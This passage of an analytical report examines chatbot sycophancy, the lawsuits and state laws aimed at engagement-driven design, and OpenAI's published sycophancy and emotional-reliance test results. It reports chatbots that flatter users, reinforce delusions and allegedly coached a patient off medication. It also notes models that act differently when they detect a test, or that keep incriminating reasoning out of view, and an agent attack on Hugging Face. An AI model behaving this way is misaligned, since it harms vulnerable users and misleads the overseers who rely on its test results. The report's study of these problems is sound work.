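- OpenAI pays any penalty five years later, and r is 10%.

G is then $1.2 billion. The table shows how large the payment must be to cancel it. The second row assumes that faster answers and other harmless improvements produce four fifths of the increase.

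| What the engaging design earns | 10% chance of paying | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $19.3 billion | $7.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $240 million | $3.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

Suits by individual families would cost OpenAI far less than the amount in the first row. By December 2026, 33 coordinated suits against the company were pending in San Francisco. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube in March. If OpenAI lost all 33 suits and paid that much in each, it would owe $198 million. Paid five years from now, that is worth about $123 million today, a tenth of what the design earned. OpenAI would have to lose about 320 such cases to cancel the gain. A jury could award much more for a death, though, and the number of suits is growing quickly.

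State governments are a bigger threat. New Mexico has won $942 million from Meta in two stages, subject to appeal. Florida and the eight states that sued in October have brought similar claims against OpenAI. If each of the nine had a one in four chance of winning as much as New Mexico, the expected cost would be $2.1 billion, or $1.3 billion in present value, slightly more than the design earned. But the states are also suing over children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers, and making ChatGPT less engaging would not remove those claims. If a third of the money were for engagement claims, the present value would fall to about $440 million, which is enough to deter the design in the second row but not the one in the first.

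A lawsuit can also cost a company money even if the company wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a defendant may have to hand over records of design decisions and internal tests, and may settle because jury awards are unpredictable. For a company about to sell shares, the release of its internal messages might hurt more than a verdict.

### Garcia and the difference between a design and an idea

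Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was an early test of whether a family could sue over a chatbot's design. Product liability law makes this easier than ordinary negligence law, because under strict liability a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. But the law covers products, not services, and it doesn't usually cover ideas, such as the philosophy in a novel.

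According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a federal court in Florida ruled on 21 May 2025 on whether Character.AI's app was a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Judge Anne Conway's conclusion that it was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. Flattery is harder to classify, because the company chooses the reward signals that produce it, but the user receives an opinion.

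Character.AI also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbots' output. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

The judge also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represented Garcia, considered the ruling on the founders especially notable. Founders who might be personally liable have a reason to worry about a product's design even if the company could easily afford the damages.

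In deciding whether the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death could go ahead, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's account was true. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits, so no court has found that Character.AI's design contributed to Setzer's death. The ruling also does not bind the California judges hearing most of the cases against OpenAI.

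### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and kept talking to him when it should have stopped. They also say OpenAI could have stopped such conversations with technology it already used on people who asked for copyrighted material.

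OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it said that if anything caused the death, it was Raine's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The word "unforeseeable" will be difficult to defend, since Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has said publicly that the company foresaw some of the harm to users, though she was not talking about this case specifically.

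The Raines' case had not reached trial by 1 December 2026, more than 15 months after they sued. In February, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits, including theirs, and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service.

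American courts disagree about whether online platforms are products or services. National Law Review contrasts a 2023 California ruling that Facebook was more like a service with a federal ruling that considered the features of several platforms separately. If Schulman follows the first approach, the families will lose their strict liability claims and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. If he follows the second, the outcome may depend on whether a feature such as ChatGPT's memory is more like a machine part or more like speech.

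### What the states allege

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. He accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of encouraging young users to become dependent on it. In September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, and the court had not ruled by November, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*.

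On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that large parts of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, they also allege a public nuisance and seek financial penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

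Because the states are suing mainly over deception, they can avoid two problems the families face. A false statement about safety can break consumer protection law whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and a state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. But OpenAI could easily reduce its future liability for deception by promising less. A company that plainly warned users that its chatbot might flatter them could keep the flattery and weaken the deception claim.

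The allegations may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media has found that some of the teenage version's protections don't work as intended.

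### The suits filed since

Most of the newer private suits concern adults or older models. On the day the eight states sued, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed suits on behalf of two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. The same lawyers also sued for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), his father alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement and that the chatbot drew his son into dark philosophical conversations. No court has tested these claims.

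On 27 October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death in February. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she reportedly died.

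Her parents' lawyers say that OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The Raines made a similar comparison. If the lawyers are right about the difference, it is some evidence that legal costs influence OpenAI's rules, because publishers and authors have been suing AI companies for years. But copied text is much easier to recognise than bad medical advice, so OpenAI may have had a technical reason for making the copyright rule stricter.

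OpenAI is also fighting three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again on 25 November. A ruling in its favour would help OpenAI in San Francisco but wouldn't bind Schulman.

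Some new lawsuits do not make engagement more costly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and campaign groups have asked a San Francisco court to block several companies from developing dangerous models. If these cases succeed, they will cost OpenAI money whether or not ChatGPT flatters its users.

### Rules aimed at engagement

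In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The orders set no penalties for what the answers might reveal, but they required the companies to describe their practices in writing to a regulator that could later sue them.

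New York, California and Washington have gone further and passed laws on companion chatbots.

| Law | In force | Main requirements | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Remind users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a person. Detect suicidal talk and refer the user to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day, in a case brought by the attorney general |
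| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Have a plan for conversations about suicide. Remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, in a case brought by an injured user |
| Washington's HB 2225 (2026) | January 2027 | Prevent chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor | Claims under the state's consumer protection law |

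New York's penalty is too small to affect a large company. If a court counted one violation a day, a full year of violations would cost $5.5 million, less than half a percent of the $1.2 billion in the earlier example. A penalty that size might still worry the maker of a small companion app.

California's remedy could cost far more, because the damages add up across users. If 1.2 million people each proved one violation, OpenAI would owe $1.2 billion. But each person would have to show an injury, and a missing break reminder rarely injures anyone. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted reward schedules that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

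Washington's law comes closest to regulating flattery. The techniques it bans chatbots from using on minors include excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use, and displays of loneliness or guilt when the minor tries to leave. The ban does not protect adults, but it covers several of the goodbye messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested on them.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, the country's internet regulator said providers should not make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and told companies that offer emotional companionship not to obstruct users who want to leave. In July 2026, shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like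 agents.

These withdrawals happened much faster than any change that followed an American lawsuit. A Chinese company can't expect to keep a product on sale while it spends years contesting a rule in court, so the delay t in the formula is close to zero and p is close to one. The withdrawals are weak evidence that the rules made chatbots safer, because the disabled agents presumably included harmless ones that users had enjoyed creating.

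### Adults and ordinary flattery

Most of the American rules protect children or deal with suicidal conversations. The lawyers who asked for the San Francisco cases to be coordinated listed five wrongful-death suits, three of them over the deaths of adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The break reminders in California's law would not have reached any of those three.

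An adult who depends on a chatbot but has no physical injury may have no legal claim. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had designed its products to be addictive, because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. Mondaq presents the case as a warning to people suing AI companies. Other states' laws may be more favorable to plaintiffs.

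Ordinary flattery is even less likely to lead to legal liability. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a million people that they were right in a family quarrel, and each suffers a loss they would value at $50. The total harm is $50 million, but p is nearly zero because no one has a claim worth a lawyer's time and few know they were harmed.

A company that responds only to its legal costs would therefore train its chatbot to handle suicidal users carefully and add reminders for teenagers, but leave in place the everyday sycophancy that makes people like the product. The families' suits might reduce that sycophancy indirectly. If a court in a death case found that sycophantic training was a design defect, OpenAI might find it cheaper to reduce sycophancy for everyone than to identify the users at risk.

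### The companies' objections

OpenAI's best defence is to dispute causation. National Law Review, discussing the Wan case, notes that a harmful outcome alone does not establish legal responsibility. The experiments on flattery don't show what caused any particular death, and many of the people in these cases had other troubles. California law helps the families somewhat, because a defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm but doesn't have to be its only cause.

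Courts might still miss a harm that a large experiment would reveal. Suppose that 70 people in 100,000 have a crisis with a candid chatbot and 105 in 100,000 have one with a flattering chatbot. The flattering chatbot then causes a third of the 105 crises. But each crisis would probably have happened anyway, so if the court had no other evidence, all 105 people could lose their lawsuits. Chat logs can help, because they show what the chatbot told a particular person and when. A regulator could act on the experiment alone.

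One objection is that adults make their own choices and can choose an agreeable chatbot. Business Standard raises this point about people who act on a chatbot's advice, but adds that companies ought to know their products influence people. The objection is strong when someone knowingly picks a flirtatious character, but weaker when someone asks for an honest opinion and gets praise, because they didn't choose to be flattered. A rule that made chatbots candid by default and let adults ask for something softer would meet much of this objection.

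The free speech objection applies more strongly to some rules than others. A reminder to take a break adds a sentence to the conversation, while a ban on excessive praise limits what the chatbot can say. Washington's law is therefore more likely than New York's to conflict with the First Amendment, even though it targets engagement more directly. Conway's ruling left open a question that could reach the Supreme Court, according to National Law Review.

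Rules can also restrict too much. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots, saying that it could amount to a total ban for minors. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to refuse difficult conversations altogether, because someone harmed by a chatbot's reply can sue, but a lonely person it turned away probably can't.

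OpenAI objects to being singled out. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to the states by calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". He made the same complaint about California's suit, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The objection doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, since other companies' conduct wouldn't excuse its own. But it is a fair point about deterrence, because users who want flattery could move to a rival, as Meta says teenagers do when they reach a time limit. The companion laws avoid this problem within each state because they apply to every provider.

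## Have chatbots become less flattering since 2025?

OpenAI will probably tell the courts that it has made ChatGPT safer over the past year, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That defence would be partly right about flattery. ChatGPT flattered people much less after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and an outside audit found a similar drop. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT has improved since then, because OpenAI's scores have both risen and fallen and the company has changed its tests.

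### The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5

By August 2025, OpenAI had built the sycophancy test it lacked in April and had begun training against flattery, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. It had the model respond to conversations that resembled real ones, scored how sycophantic each response was, and used the score as a reward signal.

OpenAI then measured sycophancy in two ways. In an offline test on a fixed set of messages that might draw out a bad reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the everyday version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning version scored 0.040, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

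The live result is more convincing because real people wrote the messages, but OpenAI called it preliminary and gave only the relative fall. A 69% fall would leave about one flattering reply in 32 if GPT-4o's rate was one in 10, or about one in 320 if it was one in 100. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it withdrew in April, so GPT-5 did more than undo that mistake.

Training a model on a flattery score can also teach it to avoid only the flattery that the score detects. Suppose the scorer catches gushing compliments but misses an answer that gives five reasons for quitting a job and one against. Training would remove the compliments and leave the lopsided advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, lopsided arguments swayed people's decisions more than compliments did. A test with the same scorer would still show a large improvement, and OpenAI did not say whether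 it tested GPT-5 with the scorer it had trained on.

### Uneven scores on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test for emotional reliance that OpenAI introduced in October 2025. The test used conversations that OpenAI's models had handled badly, and measured the share of replies that followed its rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7%, and an update on 3 October scored 97.6%. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, neither figure is an estimate of how ChatGPT behaves with ordinary users.

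Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a score of 68.8% for the same August version. The model was the same, so the test must have changed. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change, but it didn't explain the 18-point difference, which reduced the October update's apparent gain from 47 points to 30.

By 2026, OpenAI had replaced the fixed conversations for this purpose, partly because its models scored too well on some older tests for the results to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the new version, in which a simulated user reacts to the chatbot's replies and every reply counts, not only the last. The table adds results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that ChatGPT adopted for everyday chats in August.

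| Published | Kind of test | Share of replies that kept to the rules on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last reply in a fixed conversation | GPT-5 (August) 50.7%, GPT-5 (October) 97.6% |
| November 2025 | Last reply in a fixed conversation, rescored | GPT-5 (August) 68.8%, GPT-5 (October) 98.6%, GPT-5.1 Instant 94.5% |
| July 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user, reasoning models | GPT-5.1 85.7%, GPT-5.2 95.3%, GPT-5.4 98.5%, GPT-5.5 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.3% |
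| August 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user, everyday models | GPT-5.3 Instant 98.7%, GPT-5.5 Instant 96.5%, its June update 98.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.1% |

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different reports, so only figures within a row can show a trend. Even within a row, newer models are not always better. In July's results, 8.5% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the rules, more than five times the rate for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed about half of that increase.

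Small differences per reply can add up over a conversation. In August's results, the June update broke the rules in 1.1% of replies and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.9%. If replies were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 20 replies would be 20% for the June update and 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI considered the two models comparable on this test.

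OpenAI has released at least two models after they scored worse than their predecessors on tests like these. GPT-5.1 Instant, which the company described as more conversational, scored lower than the October version of GPT-5 on emotional reliance and on replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania. Early live measurements also suggested a slight worsening on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model in November 2025, a month after Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The model still scored better than the August version of GPT-5, and OpenAI has not published the score that would have stopped the launch.

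In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules on self-harm in 90.1% of replies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the June update. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that undesirable replies had not increased in live experiments, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

Live results are a fair reason to overrule a test built from worst cases if the live test is large enough. In July, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed reply about mental health in 0.03% of turns. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 replies would contain about three disallowed ones, and a rise to six could easily be chance. OpenAI wrote in November that its live measurements had wide error bars because bad replies were rare and its A/B tests were relatively small.

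OpenAI has since found a partial way around this. It takes past conversations with real users, removes the chatbot's last reply, has the new model write another one and labels the result. Using this method, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would reduce disallowed mental health replies from 0.03% to 0.02%. But the old model has already shaped these conversations, so replacing only the last reply won't reveal whether the new model would gradually lead people somewhere worse over 50 messages.

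OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in tests with simulated users.

These results are about dependence and crisis, and a chatbot could praise terrible business plans without failing any of the tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.1 and both of its reports on GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy. The July report on GPT-5.6 does include indirect evidence, from a test of whether someone reading a model's written reasoning could tell that a user's suggestion had influenced its answer. On some moral questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention the suggestion. Users' suggestions evidently still influenced some of its answers, though the test wasn't designed to show how often.

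### An audit of ChatGPT as people use it

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) independently tested GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a "seeker" who brought conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-scientific ideas to ChatGPT. The 56 conversations started from 14 opening messages and ran for 20 turns each. For half of them, research assistants pasted every message into the ChatGPT website by hand. The other half went through the API, which nearly all researchers rely on.

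The assistants checked each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as raising the emotional stakes or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. For example, if a user wrote that the streetlights flicker whenever he thinks about his late father, a reply that called him unusually perceptive and told him the signals were real might get 1 for sycophancy and 3 for reinforcing a delusion. A reply that suggested a faulty bulb and asked how he had been sleeping would score on the good behaviours instead.

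The score for a behaviour is the sum of its strength ratings divided by the number of turns. If four replies out of 20 each get a 3 for reinforcing a delusion, the score is 0.6. Twelve replies that each get a 1 give the same score, although four strong endorsements at the end of a conversation could do more damage than a dozen mild ones spread through it. Kirgis and colleagues found conversations with nearly identical totals that developed very differently from turn to turn.

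On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, but the two models differed little in good behaviour. GPT-5 was less likely to encourage delusions but not much more likely to challenge them. It was still sycophantic, rarely pushed back, and recommended outside help about as often as GPT-4o.

The audit was small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours. But the main results held with each grader's scores, including those of GPT-5, the third judge.

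Differences between the website and the API make outside testing less reliable. OpenAI offers API versions that are supposed to let researchers evaluate the chatbot that the public uses. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it recommended outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, by a smaller margin. When the researchers tested the same API version two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. A researcher who tested only the API could have reached conclusions that were wrong about the public product or that held for only a few weeks.

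### Newer models and other companies

Kirgis and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5. Transluce's simulated conversations, described earlier, suggest that newer models have improved most in handling obvious crises. Their tendency to agree with users in everyday conversations has probably changed less, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still favoured the user's side.

Companies' own scores can't be used to rank them, since each company can choose its own prompts and grader. An outside measure such as the Pander Score is more useful for ranking them. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better on it than Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

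### Reminders, parental controls and age checks

OpenAI has also added safeguards around the model. In its reply to the eight states, it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, Newsroom America reported. It also has a system that combines signs of danger from several conversations. OpenAI says Astra made significant gains on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, which it tested with and without that system.

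The published evidence is most detailed for teenagers. In August 2026, OpenAI began to publish separate scores for how well its models follow its stricter rules for teenage users. On difficult conversations about eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8%, compared with 63.5% for the June update. On emotional reliance, it scored 92.1%, compared with 93.7% for the June update. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences, even for the 17-point gap on eating disorders, so the test is probably small. Astra later scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teenage categories, including emotional reliance, after OpenAI built the rules into Astra's post-training.

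The rules for teenagers help only if ChatGPT identifies the user as a teenager, and OpenAI's age-prediction system has misclassified many minors as adults. Some of the rules also stop applying at 18. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with minors, but for adults it has a vaguer rule that a model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

A break reminder works only if people take the break. OpenAI's August report mentions the reminders, but its scores cover the model's replies, not whether anyone closed the app. Parents have to set up parental controls themselves, and few people change settings, as Meta found with like counts, so the controls may reach few of the families that need them. OpenAI could test its reminders at little expense by withholding them from a random group of adults in long sessions and comparing how long both groups stayed and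 how soon they came back.

### Why a good score may not mean less flattery

OpenAI gives each model one emotional reliance score, but users can choose a friendlier personality or write their own instructions. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the warmest version behaves.

The tests also excluded memory. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't affect the next. This is good experimental practice, but a devoted user's ChatGPT may remember months of personal conversations, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The test conversations were also only twenty turns long, while some users talk to the same chatbot for months.

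Models may also recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with real users. OpenAI tracks "metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it, and lists models' awareness of being tested among the limits of its alignment results. Most of those results concern agents breaking rules rather than chatbots flattering people, but a simulated user who spends 20 turns on a conspiracy theory may also be easy to identify as a test. Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial check, because OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there.

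Live measurements largely avoid this last problem because the users are real. The 69% and 75% falls for GPT-5, though preliminary, are therefore more valuable than any of the later offline scores.

### What companies could publish

The simplest improvement would be for OpenAI to test every new model on the same conversations with the same grader, and to include GPT-4o's results for comparison. Willison complained that the company gives "vanishingly little detail" about what its current tests contain beyond category names such as "emotional reliance". Developers could train on the conversations if all of them were public, so an outside body could hold most of them and release a sample.

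OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on certain tests. To judge those launches, outsiders would also need to know what score blocks a release, whether any candidate has ever scored that badly, and the usage figures for the models OpenAI released despite lower scores.

Flattery rates for the heaviest users would matter more than a better overall average. Suppose the heaviest 1% of users send 20% of all messages, and ChatGPT flatters them in 5% of its replies and everyone else in 1%. The overall rate is 1.8%. If a new model halves the rate for everyone else but raises it to 6% for the heaviest users, the overall rate falls to 1.6%. OpenAI could then truthfully announce an improvement even though the chatbot had become worse for the people most at risk. To avoid this, it could publish separate rates for each level of use, along with how often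 users in each group later showed signs of crisis.

None of these figures would show whether flattery harms people over months, or whether they would keep using the chatbot without it. Answering those questions would take the long comparison proposed earlier, with a more candid version. Kirgis and colleagues make the more basic request for a public record of when a model changes, because without one an auditor can't know which version of the chatbot the results describe.

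Companies have a reason not to publish their safety test results, because evidence that they released a model after it failed a test would help every family suing over that model. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting the results in confidence and publishing only comparisons between companies. Without such a rule, the most revealing records will probably come out through the lawsuits, years after the models have been retired.
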